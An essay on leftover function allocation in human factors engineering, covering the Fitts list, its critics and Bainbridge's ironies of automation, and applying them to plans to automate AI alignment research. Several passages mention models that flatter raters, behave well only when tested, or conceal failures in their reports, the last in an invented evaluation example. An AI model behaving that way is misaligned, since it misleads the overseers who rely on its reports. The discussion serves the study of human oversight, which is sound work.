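# Leftover Function Allocation: Automating What Can Be Automated and Leaving People the Rest

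## What leftover function allocation is

Leftover function allocation is the practice of automating every task a machine can do and giving people the rest. The term is used in human factors engineering, which studies how people work with machines and how to design for both. Robert Bailey's textbook *Human Performance Engineering* (1982) lists it among several strategies for dividing a system's work between its operators and its equipment. The usual example is the modern airliner, whose automation flies most of an ordinary trip while the pilots do what it cannot.

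AI companies have begun handing research on AI safety to AI systems. If they divide the work by the leftover rule, human researchers will keep only the decisions that no system can yet make to an acceptable standard. Those decisions could be rare, ambiguous and very hard, and researchers may have learned to make them by doing the routine work that machines would now do. Whether this is a real danger depends partly on facts about expertise, which other trades have been collecting for decades, and partly on what exactly the leftover rule is and what else a designer could do.

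### Functions and their allocation

A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, whoever or whatever does it. *Automation*, a chapter in a guide to human factors in aircraft maintenance, tells designers to list what must happen without specifying how. Its worked example is a machine that uses ultrasound to find aircraft tyres whose layers are separating. The design team lists six functions: set the system for the tyre size, mount the tyre, run the test, interpret the data, dismount the tyre, and shut down. The list doesn't imply that a technician mounts the tyre. A robot might do it, or a better design might not need the tyre mounted at all. The chapter gives four options for the setup step alone, from a technician using a printed look-up table to a computer that reads a bar code inside the tyre and positions the probes itself.

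Function allocation means deciding which functions go to people, which to machines and which to both. *Function Allocation*, an entry in the professional reference work Usability BoK, mentions several factors a designer could weigh, including error rates, fatigue, cost, hazards, technical feasibility, ethics, and whether people want to do the task. Most strategies consider only one or two of these.

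Bailey distinguished five strategies for allocating functions. Under leftover allocation, the designer considers only whether a machine can perform each function, gives the machine every function it can perform, and leaves the rest to people. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the same rule but takes it from a later classification by William Rouse (1991), which has only three strategies.

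Comparison allocation gives each function to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Its best-known aid is the Fitts list, eleven statements from 1951 about what people and machines each do better. When a machine can do a job passably and a person can do it well, comparison allocation gives the job to the person, whereas leftover allocation automates it.

Economic allocation assigns a function to a person or a machine according to cost. Inagaki explains that even where the technology exists, a human operator keeps the function if automating it would cost more than hiring one. Quality matters only in that the person or machine must meet a minimum standard.

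Bailey's humanized strategy reverses the procedure. The designer first puts together a job worth a person's doing, then gives the rest to the machine. Usability BoK describes a similar procedure without using the name. It has designers combine tasks into jobs with responsibility and variety in mind, check the result against criteria that include job satisfaction and well-being, and revise the allocation if it fails. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) contrasts a machine that serves as the long arm of the person with a person who serves as the long arm of the machine, filling a gap in the automation.

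Flexible allocation applies to functions that both people and machines can perform. Someone chooses between person and machine when the function needs doing, and can change the choice later, as a driver does with a car's speed control. Inagaki's example is steering an aircraft along its route (lateral navigation) and managing its height (vertical navigation). Pilots usually do both at takeoff. During the climb they may keep lateral navigation and leave vertical navigation to the automation. They often hand over both during the cruise, and may take one back during the descent. Designers who fixed the allocation permanently would have only four arrangements to choose from, and Inagaki finds none of them practical.

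Of the five, leftover allocation is the only one whose rule contains no fact about people. The economic rule at least has a wage in it. Inagaki objects to both on the ground that neither reflects any human characteristic, with the result that operators may not even know which functions are theirs. (A further approach, complementary allocation, plans the joint work of people and machines so that each supports the other, and does not begin by splitting a list.)

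### Why designers choose leftovers

The classic defence comes from Alphonse Chapanis, one of the founders of human factors engineering. Later writers tend to reduce it to a slogan about mechanizing whatever you can, but the original 1970 passage, which Hollnagel (2004) quotes at some length in *Automation and Human Work*, is more careful. Chapanis first describes how engineers behave, given the nature of their work and "the economics of modern life", and concedes that many human factors specialists had written against this behaviour. He then argues that machines do a great many things faster, more reliably and with fewer errors than people, and that human labour is expensive, and concludes that it is "reasonable to mechanize everything that can be mechanized".

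These were good reasons in 1970 and still are. But they concern only the functions that the machine takes over, not the remaining functions or the person who has to perform them.

Hollnagel criticizes this way of designing, but he writes that Chapanis's argument makes good sense if designers automate only what they can automate completely. They must be able to guarantee that the automation will always work correctly and will never suddenly need a person to step in. To do that, they must have foreseen every condition the system could meet, and systems for which this is true are "few and far between". With this condition, the principle is sound but applies to few systems. Designers usually apply it without the condition, and then have to hope that the people in the system can cope with whatever reaches them.

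A less flattering reason for the popularity of leftover allocation is that it is easy to apply. To compare people with machines properly, a designer needs data on how each performs in the particular setting, and Inagaki cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan's complaint that such data mostly do not exist. To build a good job, a designer needs to know what makes a job good. Leftover allocation requires only knowing what machines can do, which engineers already know. It can even happen without anyone choosing it. *Automation* describes maintenance shops where someone gets excited about a new device and then looks for a use for it. The shops automate one task after another this way, and the technicians do whatever tasks remain.

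The results can be excellent by the measures engineers use. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report for NASA on cockpit automation, credits the approach with better fuel efficiency, more accurate navigation, and highly reliable systems generally. The complaints are about the tasks left to people, which Bainbridge (1983) identified in "Ironies of Automation" as part of the trouble.

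### The two sets of leftovers

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods divide the tasks left to people into two sets in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), in a passage that the engineer John Allspaw quotes in the essay *A Mature Role for Automation*. The first set contains tasks that are too infrequent or too expensive to be worth automating. These are often trivial, like sweeping up, feeding a conveyor belt, or putting together a product that the factory makes only a few of at a time. The second set contains tasks that are too complex, too rare or too irregular to automate, including some that the designers could not analyse or did not imagine.

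Sweeping floors and troubleshooting failures that nobody imagined have little in common, but they end up in the same job because no machine does either. Hollnagel and Woods make the general point that the limits of the technology, not the abilities of people, determine which tasks remain. Some of the remaining tasks may suit people very well, but only by luck, because suitability is not part of the rule.

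Strictly applied, the leftover rule as Inagaki states it would leave people no trivial tasks. A machine can sweep a floor, so the rule would give it the sweeping whatever the cost. Trivial leftovers come from the economic rule, which most employers apply at the same time without saying so. *A Mature Role for Automation* also quotes Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), who describe this mixed practice: designers automate each subsystem wherever that is economical and leave the operator to manage the rest. Inagaki distinguishes the two rules. In *機能配分* (2018), a Japanese teaching text whose title means "function allocation", he describes leftovers as what remains once the machine has eaten the tasty parts. He writes that these are often the troublesome tasks, whereas the economic rule tends to leave people monotonous ones, and he gives the example of Chaplin tightening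 bolts in *Modern Times*.

This helps reconcile critics who seem to disagree. *Automation* warns that designers automate any task that is even slightly challenging cognitively and leave workers the dullest jobs. Inagaki's text warns of nearly the reverse. Both can be right, even about the same person. In the cockpits that Johnson studied, automation performs almost every function in normal flight. The pilots have the rare, hard job of noticing and handling whatever goes wrong outside normal conditions, and the clerical job of converting air traffic controllers' instructions into a format that the flight computer accepts. Johnson describes the human functions as so scattered across the flight deck and so incoherent that the pilots' overall role may become ambiguous.

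The human share also changes over time. Hollnagel sorts the control of a process into four layers. Tracking keeps a few quantities within narrow limits, and regulating moves the system from one state to another. Monitoring means interpreting how the whole system is doing and choosing a plan, and targeting means setting the goals. Automation started with tracking, in devices like the flying-ball governor that held an engine's speed steady, and has since moved up the layers, so people now mostly monitor and set targets. Under the leftover rule, every technical advance changes somebody's job, whether or not anyone has thought about that job.

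### Alignment research and the plan to automate it

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. The problem arises because developers train language models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs score well on examples and ratings. A model can score well and still have learned something other than what developers wanted, such as flattering the people who rate it, or behaving well only in situations that resemble tests. So alignment researchers devise better training methods, study the internal workings of models, and build evaluations, which are tests meant to draw out bad behaviour before a model is released to the public. Much of the daily work is ordinary computer work, such as writing code, running jobs and reading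 long records of model behaviour. Some of it is judging what a result means and deciding what to try next.

The best-known version of the plan to have AI do this research dates from 2022. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in the essay *A Minimal Viable Product for Alignment* that human researchers didn't need to solve the whole problem themselves, only to build an AI system capable and aligned enough to help align its more powerful successors. Later that year, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu argued in OpenAI's *Our Approach to Alignment Research* that because research is easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the work of AI systems. In July 2023 OpenAI turned the idea into a programme called Superalignment, which aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years.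 The company promised the programme a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Leike and the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left, but the plan survived.

That plan is leftover allocation if people keep the reviewing only until a machine can do it, and allocation by comparison if they keep it because they are good at it. An observer might not be able to tell which rule is being used on the day the plan starts.

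### One evaluation, four jobs

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether a new language model conceals its own failures. It gives the model 2,000 programming tasks, each containing a fault the model cannot repair, and checks whether the model's final report admits the failure. A person or a machine must do each of the six steps in this work: write the code for the test, run it, read the transcripts (the full records of what the model did), decide whether the result is an artefact, choose the next question and approve the computing budget for it. An artefact is a result produced by the set-up of the test rather than by the tendency under study. For example, the instructions might have limited the report to one sentence, leaving no room to mention the failure.

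Suppose that AI systems are good enough at four of the steps. They write and run the code better and more cheaply than people do. They read transcripts cheaply and acceptably well, though a person would notice more. They are also better than people at approving budgets, which here means checking a request against a ceiling, but connecting them to the company's accounts would cost more than the five minutes a manager occasionally spends on the task. No available system is good enough at spotting artefacts or choosing questions. A real team might dispute any of these assumptions.

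| Step | Leftover | Comparison | Economic | Humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code | machine | machine | machine | both |
| Run it | machine | machine | machine | machine |
| Read the transcripts | machine | person | machine | both |
| Decide whether the result is an artefact | person | person | person | person |
| Choose the next question | person | person | person | person |
| Approve the computing budget | machine | machine | person | person |

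Under the leftover rule, the researcher only makes two decisions. They receive a summary reporting, for example, that the model concealed its failure in 8 per cent of tasks, and must judge a test they neither wrote nor watched and transcripts they have not read. They can open the transcripts, but doing so is no longer anyone's job, and the next summary may already be waiting because the machine sets the pace.

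The comparison rule gives the transcripts back to the researcher, who would then see what the model wrote before considering the question of artefacts, and would probably notice all those one-sentence reports. But the researcher would also have 2,000 transcripts to read. Inagaki objects that a person who beats the machine at each of several tasks may not beat it when they all arrive together, or after many hours of the same one. So the advantage the team measured on a single transcript may be gone by the thousandth.

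The economic rule makes one person both judge and clerk. That person does the leftover job and also signs off, which combines both of Hollnagel and Woods's sets. The division of work also depends on prices. If the transcripts grew so long that machine reading cost more than a contractor's time, a human would read them again, but what that reader might learn or notice would have played no part in the decision.

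Under the humanized rule, the team must first decide what a good research job would be, and different teams would decide differently. Suppose this team wants a researcher to own a question from beginning to end. The researcher then writes the central part of the test and leaves the rest of the code to the machine. They read 200 transcripts of their choice while the machine reads all 2,000, and they make both decisions and control the budget. This is slower and more expensive than the leftover arrangement, and on the team's own assumptions some of the code will be worse, so a manager could fairly ask what the company gets for its money.

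All four rules give the person the two decisions about artefacts and questions, on the assumption that no machine is good enough at either. If next year's model is good enough at spotting artefacts, the leftover rule transfers that step to it at once, even if people still do it better. The comparison rule keeps the step with the researcher until the machine does it better, and the economic rule assigns it to whichever costs less. The humanized rule requires the team to decide again what the researcher's job should be.

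## The Fitts list and the objections to it

The Fitts list, the best-known aid to the comparison rule, is a set of eleven statements from a report on air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board was planning a new system for guiding aircraft and keeping them apart, and it paid ten psychologists to work out what research on people the planners would need. Paul Fitts led the group and edited its report.

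Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, began with four systems that the Board might build. In the first, machines would do everything. In the second, machines would control the traffic while people monitored them and took over in emergencies. In the third, machines would do most of the work, but people would perform certain critical functions. In the fourth, people would stay in control, with better computers and displays to help them. To choose among these, the Board would have to know what people did better than machines, and Fitts and his colleagues summed up what psychologists knew, or thought they knew, about this.

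| People appeared to surpass the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 appeared to surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
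| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of these statements rested on measurements. The eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took about a second and a half, on average, to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and an autopilot would have responded much faster. Other entries were closer to informed opinion, as the authors admitted. They argued for human judgement on the grounds that an experienced controller, facing an emergency with no exact precedent, can draw on similar ones he has seen or heard about, which no machine of the time could do.

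### What the authors warned about

Fitts and his colleagues presented their list as a snapshot of its time. They compared people with "present-day machines" in both columns and added that they could not foresee what engineers would build later.

Fitts and colleagues were much firmer about monitoring. People who have little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Even an alert monitor cannot make sensible decisions in an emergency without already understanding the current traffic and how it developed shortly before. They concluded that monitoring was among the worst kinds of work to give someone who has to stay alert, and advised great caution in assuming that people could take over when a complex machine broke down. They proposed instead that people do the work and machines stop them from making dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of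 space. Morris Viteles, who wrote the foreword, expected some readers to dispute this view of human monitors and wanted experiments to settle the matter.

Fitts and his colleagues also saw that people lose skills they seldom use. A pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may get worse at flying by hand, and one who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may get worse at landing. A less familiar passage describes how rearranging equipment, without automating anything, stopped assistants from learning on the job. Most of the government's en-route control centres had new flight progress boards, which controllers used to keep track of aircraft. Assistants could not see from their places what the controller was doing, so they could give little help and learned little about controlling traffic. Fitts and his colleagues thought that the government might soon have to open special schools to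 teach what assistants had picked up at the older boards.

Fitts himself came to regret the list. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou quote the remark in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011), the best-known modern defence of his work. They complain that the 1951 report gets no credit for anticipating the problems that critics later raised against it. They also cite a 1997 review that found practitioners still used the list, or a variant of it, more than any other allocation technique.

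### Whether people and machines are comparable

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan granted in 1963 that the facts in every version of the list were correct, but he objected to how designers used them. To compare a person and a machine in one table, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, and the available terms are engineering ones such as speed, force, accuracy and storage. In those terms a person is a machine with a few unusual features, and an engineer can always hope to build a better one. Jordan concluded that this comparison leads designers to try to remove people from the system altogether. He held instead that people and machines are complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the reverse, so a good system uses both.

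De Winter and Dodou reply that this contrast between flexible people and consistent machines is itself a short Fitts list. They are right, and Jordan could not avoid comparison either. But a weaker form of his objection still holds. Two things can be comparable in some respects and still work best in combination, and a table of who is better at what contains no information about how to combine them. A controller may know that radar measures distance better than a pilot's eye does, and still not know what to do when the radar and the pilot disagree.

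### The paradox of exact description

Jordan also noticed that comparing people with machines seems self-defeating, and the psychologist James Reason restated the point as a paradox in 1987. To compare a person with a machine at some function, a designer must describe the function exactly. But an exact description, ideally a mathematical one, is what an engineer needs to build a machine that performs it. So whenever the designer can make the comparison, the function should go to the machine, and people get only the functions that nobody can describe exactly. The list would then be useless as a guide, since it would give the same answer wherever it applied.

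Fitts had reached much the same conclusion in 1962. He argued that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a model from which someone could presumably build a device that performed it as well or better. Failure to build the device would only show how much psychologists still had to learn.

De Winter and Dodou consider the paradox a fallacy, because the human column of the list consists largely of abilities, such as induction and judgement, that Fitts and his colleagues did not describe in mechanical terms in 1951. This is a good reply to the paradox as Reason stated it, because comparing performance doesn't require such a description. One can compare two chess players by counting wins, without knowing how either chooses a move.

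It is less reassuring than it looks, however, because developers who train an AI system don't describe how to perform the task either. They need only a way to score its outputs, which is also what a fair comparison between a person and a machine needs. The paradox therefore returns even without exact description. If a team can score a function well enough to tell whether a person or a machine does it better, it can often use the scores to train the machine. This won't always work, because a comparison may take a few dozen scored cases where training takes many thousands, and a score that ranks performers fairly may become unreliable once a model is trained to maximize it, as when a model learns to flatter its raters. Where the argument does hold, people are left with the functions that nobody can score, so it would be hard to check whether they perform them well.

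### Costs, ties and tasks that nobody does well

Alphonse Chapanis wrote the 1951 report with nine others. By 1965 he was one of the list's critics, and in 1970 he wrote the defence of mechanizing whatever engineers can mechanize, which suggests that the question was unsettled even among the people who had first raised it. He, Price (1985) and several others complained that the list leaves out most of what a designer has to consider: cost, safety, fatigue, time pressure, job satisfaction, differences between individuals, the organization around the job, and how fast technology changes.

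Price and others added that some tasks don't fit in either column. If a person and a machine do a task equally well, the list can't be used to choose between them. If both do it badly, a designer following the list will pick whichever is less bad, when it might be wiser to redesign the system so that nobody has to do the task. In 1951, people and machines were arguably both bad at watching an automatic system for failures its designers had never imagined. People were poor monitors, and no machine could recognize a problem it hadn't been built to detect.

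De Winter and Dodou reply that no model should include every variable, because each addition tends to narrow the range of cases the model covers. Their example is a 2008 method for timing the messages a car shows its driver. The method estimates the driver's workload from age, speed and road curvature, and they doubt whether the calculations would hold outside a laboratory.

That remark makes sense for scientific theories, but a designer deciding whether to automate somebody's job cannot leave out the cost just because it makes the model untidy. Fitts and colleagues recognized this. They wrote that for any fixed budget there was probably one best combination of people and machines, but that finding it would require more than human engineering research, and they declined to discuss the economics.

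### The substitution myth

The most radical objection is that giving a function to a machine changes the human abilities that the designer compared with the machine's, so the comparison goes out of date. In 1997 Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings gave the name "substitution myth" to the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the remaining human work unchanged. Dekker and Woods (2002) applied this criticism to all Fitts-style lists in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that deciding who does what cannot work as a method, because automation transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines.

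*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a household robot that may do many things by itself, but whose owner now has to set its goals, watch its progress and correct it, which takes different skills from doing the housework. The paper also reprints a table by Sarter, Woods and Billings that contrasts what designers expect of automation with what happens. Designers expect the operator to need less knowledge, but the operator needs new knowledge and may lack the context for a decision after being left out of the earlier steps. Designers also expect automation to free the operator's attention, but the operator ends up with more things to keep track of.

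Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate the objection to substitution in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They say that substitution works only if the parts do not interact and there is no appreciable wear. A light bulb roughly meets these conditions, but a co-pilot does not, because what the captain does next depends on what the co-pilot has just done. They add that comparisons between people and machines have always rested on technological premises and so have rarely favoured people.

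Part of Hollnagel and Dekker's case against Fitts personally rests on a misattributed quotation. They quote him as saying that engineers had been busy perfecting machines and had hardly tried to improve the worker. The passage actually comes from an early nineteenth-century textbook on mechanics, which Viteles quoted in the foreword. The textbook's author went on to rank the worker above every other instrument. Viteles then described how psychologists had spent decades fitting people to equipment, and welcomed a growing movement to fit equipment to people. He was therefore arguing for nearly the opposite of the view that Hollnagel and Dekker attribute to Fitts. Their point about interacting parts doesn't depend on the quotation.

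The reply from de Winter and Dodou is weaker here than elsewhere. They argue that the list does not treat machines as simple substitutes for people, because uniquely human abilities are central to it. But one can believe that people have unique abilities and still wrongly assume that those abilities will be unaffected when a machine takes over a neighbouring task. Their better argument is that the report warns about lost skills and about taking over in emergencies, which shows that its authors did not make that assumption. However, a designer who uses only the table will miss those warnings.

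Dekker and Woods propose that designers stop asking who does what and ask instead how to make people and machines get along together. The human factors researcher Gavan Lintern answered that nobody who wants to work with engineers can take this seriously, because engineers still need an allocation. Lintern has a point, since two pilots who get along perfectly must still settle which of them is flying. Dekker and Woods's objection is better read as a reason to treat any allocation as provisional and to look again at the human tasks once people have worked with it. *Function allocation in complex systems*, a paper from the universities of Sheffield and Leeds, takes roughly this position. It keeps allocation as an explicit stage early in design, but recommends that designers involve several groups of stakeholders, use evidence, frame the choice in terms of risk, and repeat the process.

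### The list as a description of what happens

De Winter and Dodou's main defence of the list is that critics have misunderstood its purpose. In their view, it is a scientific theory meant to explain or predict the allocations that designers make, not a tool for making them. They judge it by six criteria for theories and find that it meets them all: its assumptions are plausible, its explanation fits what psychologists know, people can understand it, it is simple, it describes existing systems, and it applies to new ones. They think it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function when the machine surpasses the person and otherwise don't.

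They also argue that the Fitts list, unlike the critics' theories of complementarity and teamwork, could be proved false. Those theories include no rule for deciding whether to automate a given function, so nobody can check them against what designers do.

As evidence, they cite the observation that in existing systems machines usually collect data and run automatic controls, while operators identify the state of the system, diagnose faults, plan and decide. This fits both the list and the leftover rule, because machines of the period were better than people at collecting data and also good enough at it, but were neither better nor good enough at diagnosis. To tell which rule designers follow, one would need functions that a machine performs acceptably but a person performs better. If designers automate those too, as they may have done with telephone menus, they are following the leftover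 rule, or perhaps saving money, and the list describes their behaviour wrongly.

The list of things people do better than machines has also shrunk. De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that computers had overtaken people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognizing faces and reading lips. They still wrote that people in highly automated systems kept track of the bigger picture by perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. Language models now do some of each. A defender can say that the comparison rule is the same and only its application has changed, but then the theory is just that rule, without the eleven statements, and each generation has to make the comparison again.

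### A test with a robot arm

Designers often use the list, but experiments that test it directly are hard to find. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues ran one with 26 participants at Delft University of Technology (*Fitts' List Revisited*, 2025). The task imitated blending, in which a worker grinds damage off a metal surface such as a fan blade. Participants held handlebars on a robot arm and pressed its tool against a screen that showed three dark rectangles of "damage". Pressing harder removed the damage faster, up to a limit, and pressing outside the rectangles created new damage.

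The researchers divided the work into two functions, moving the tool and pressing it down, and assigned each to either the person or the robot. Every participant tried all four combinations, with two minutes of practice and five trials for each. When the robot did both, it strayed off the damage at fixed points, and the participant had to press a button to stop it. The Fitts list implies that the person should move the tool, because that takes perception and adaptability, and that the robot should supply the steady force.

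| Who moved the tool | Who pressed | Median time (seconds) | Median new damage (points) | Median frustration (0 to 100) | Median sense of own autonomy (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 110 | 0 | 24 | 20.5 |
| Person | Robot | 113 | 21 | 29 | 18.5 |
| Robot | Person | 109 | 12,368 | 66 | 6.5 |
| Robot | Robot | 91 | 5,269 | 10 | 4.5 |

The mixed arrangement that follows the list was clearly better than the other one. Participants did less new damage, felt less frustrated and rated the system as more useful. But neither mixed arrangement was faster or did less damage than working by hand. Having the robot press did make the work physically easier, and people liked it more. The robot working under supervision was fastest of all, so a manager who cared only about speed would give it both functions.

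The results also bear on the substitution myth, although Mol and colleagues present them as support for Fitts. Participants pressed the tool themselves whether they or the robot moved it, so they nominally kept the same function. But their median frustration rose from 24 to 66 when the robot took over the movement, probably because they had to time their pressing to a path they had not chosen. Median new damage also rose, from zero to more than 12,000 points, but results varied so much between people that the difference was not quite statistically significant.

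These results can't settle much about intellectual work. The damage was black and easy to see, so nobody had to decide what counted as damage. The computer scored every press, whereas a researcher often learns only much later, if at all, whether a judgement was right. Nobody worked long enough to gain or lose a skill. The experimenters point out that the task was abstract and the sessions short, that 22 of the 26 participants were men, and that their questionnaire about autonomy was new and not fully validated. The experiment does show that one can test an allocation, including its effect on the people in it, in about an afternoon per participant.

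### How comparison turns into leftovers

If machines keep improving, the comparison rule and the leftover rule tend to give people the same job. Let *m* be the quality of the machine's work on a function, *h* the quality of the person's, and *a* the lowest acceptable quality. The leftover rule leaves the function with people only while *m* is below *a*, and the comparison rule leaves it with them until *m* exceeds *h*.

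If people do acceptable work, so that *h* is at least *a*, the two rules disagree only when *m* is at least *a* but no higher than *h*.

This example reuses the invented research team from earlier, with invented scores. The acceptable standard is 70 for each of three functions. The researcher scores 90 at reading transcripts, 80 at spotting artefacts and 85 at choosing questions. Four successive models score as follows.

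| Model | Transcripts | Artefacts | Questions | Leftover rule leaves the researcher | Comparison rule leaves the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 50 | 30 | artefacts, questions | all three |
| Second | 85 | 75 | 45 | questions | all three |
| Third | 95 | 85 | 60 | questions | questions |
| Fourth | 97 | 92 | 75 | nothing | questions |

With the third model, the two rules give the researcher the same job, so a team that had always followed the comparison rule would have given its researcher exactly the leftover job without ever deciding to. The two jobs don't converge steadily, though. They differ by one function with the first model, two with the second, none with the third, and one with the fourth. The difference at a given time depends on how many functions machines perform acceptably but not yet better than people. That number will be small if machines improve quickly,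 or if the acceptable standard is already close to the best that people can do. For a team with low standards and excellent researchers, the two rules could produce different jobs for years.

The rules can also give different results when both the person and the machine fall short of the standard. If the researcher scores 50 at some function and the machine scores 60, the leftover rule leaves it with the researcher because the machine isn't good enough, while the comparison rule gives it to the machine because the researcher is worse. Price and others said the list ignores this case, and neither rule handles it well, since the work is unacceptable either way.

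In practice the convergence may come sooner than the scores imply, because *h* is hard to measure. A company tests each new model before using it, but would have to make a special effort to keep testing its own researchers. A team without a current figure for *h* can still check whether the machine's work is acceptable. If it automates on that basis, it is following the leftover rule, even if it calls its policy something else.

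*h* can also fall. Suppose that after the third model takes over the transcripts and the artefacts, the researcher gradually loses touch with what the models do, and the researcher's score for choosing questions drops from 85 to 70. The fourth model scores 75, so under the comparison rule it takes over a function that the researcher would have kept at the old score. The comparison would be accurate when the team made it, but its result would be partly due to the earlier allocations. Whether researchers' judgement declines in this way when they stop doing the routine work is an empirical question, and the 1951 warning about pilots and their autopilots does not settle it.

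## Why the work left to people becomes harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known argument that automation can make people's remaining work harder. Her 1983 paper was mostly about the operators of industrial plants, but also covered those of aircraft. Barry Strauch's 2017 tribute places the paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Operators' errors had helped cause the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems that would not need operators.

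Bainbridge saw two ironies in trying to get rid of the operator. The first is that designers' own mistakes can cause much of the trouble in running a plant. The second is that designers still need somebody to do whatever they can't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designers may have given little thought to helping with them.

These tasks were mainly watching the automation and taking over when it failed. Fitts and his colleagues had warned in 1951 that people get bored monitoring machines. Bainbridge agreed, but she argued that even an operator who stayed alert would have an impossible job. A computer decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, so the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which is a problem if the company automated the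 decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough. The automation may also hide a fault. For example, a controller that compensates for a slow leak will keep the readings steady until it can no longer compensate.

The operator takes over after something has gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than usual and fewer distractions. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that.

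Later in the paper she claims more generally that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult. She doesn't say it always does, and some of the studies she cites suggest the opposite. In one, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot gave them time to think.

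### Selection and dependence

This claim is easily confused with a simpler one, that the average difficulty of people's work rises when machines take the easy cases. Suppose a clinic has a machine deal with every patient who has a cold, and a doctor sees everyone else. The doctor's average patient is now sicker and harder to diagnose, so the doctor makes more mistakes per patient. This is a selection effect, because no individual patient has become harder to diagnose.

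But perhaps the doctor used to spot pneumonia partly because it looked different from the forty colds seen that week. Without the colds, the same case is harder to recognize. In a dependence effect like this one, a hard task becomes harder because the easy work that supported it is gone. The easy work may have supplied comparisons, as here, or up-to-date knowledge of the situation, as it did for Bainbridge's operators. It may also have supplied practice, since she held that people develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge. In the earlier example of the AI evaluation, the researcher who judges a result without having read the transcripts has lost up-to-date knowledge of the situation, and in time may lose the practice too.

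Both effects raise the doctor's error rate, so the new rate can't be used to tell them apart. A better test is to give people the same hard cases with and without the easy ones. If they do worse without the easy ones, there is a dependence effect. They might instead do better, for instance because they are less tired. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that comes close to this test, in which people detected a system's failures better when controlling it by hand than when monitoring automation.

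### A thousand cases

An invented example shows how much the distinction matters. A person handles 1,000 cases, 800 easy and 200 hard. The person gets 1 per cent of the easy cases and 20 per cent of the hard ones wrong, making 48 errors (8 + 40), or 4.8 per cent of all cases. Then a machine takes over the easy cases and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong.

| Arrangement | Machine's errors | Person's errors | Person's error rate | Total errors |
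|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person does everything | none | 48 | 4.8% | 48 |
| Machine takes easy cases, person unchanged | 4 | 40 | 20% | 44 |
| Machine takes easy cases, person gets worse | 4 | 50 | 25% | 54 |
| Machine takes easy cases, person gets better | 4 | 30 | 15% | 34 |

In the second row, the person's error rate has more than quadrupled even though the person hasn't changed, and the service as a whole has improved slightly. A manager who looked only at the staff's error rate would wrongly conclude that automation had made them much worse at their work. In the third row, automation has made them somewhat worse, and the service as a whole performs worse than before.

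Let *r* be the rise in the person's error rate on hard cases. The machine prevents 800 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 4 errors on easy cases, and the rise adds 200 × *r* errors on hard ones. These are equal when *r* is 0.02, so the person's error rate on hard cases can rise by only 2 percentage points, from 20 to 22 per cent, before automation adds more errors than it prevents. Even a perfect machine would prevent only 8 errors, because people already made few errors on easy cases, and so would allow a rise of only 4 points.

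Hard cases may also matter more. If an error on a hard case costs ten times as much as an error on an easy one, the equation becomes 10 × 200 × *r* = 4, and the break-even rise shrinks to 0.2 points. In general,

break-even rise = (easy cases ÷ hard cases) × (person's error rate on easy cases − machine's error rate on them) ÷ (cost of a hard error relative to an easy one).

The first factor favours automation when hard cases are rare. With 950 easy cases and 50 hard ones, the person's error rate on the hard cases could rise by 9.5 percentage points before the total number of errors increased. If an error on a hard case did ten times as much harm as one on an easy case, the rate could rise by only 0.95 points before total harm increased.

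Changes this small are difficult to detect. By the usual formula for sample sizes (80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level), an organization would need about 6,500 hard cases before automation and as many after it to detect a rise from 20 to 22 per cent, and about 630,000 of each to detect a rise to 20.2 per cent. It could be well past the break-even point without knowing it. The break-even calculation also covers only accuracy. An employer would weigh the saved labour against any extra errors, and might accept quite a few.

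### Sorting mammograms on paper

Breast screening is a good place to look for both effects because nearly all mammograms are of healthy women, AI can sort the images by risk, and later diagnoses show who had cancer.

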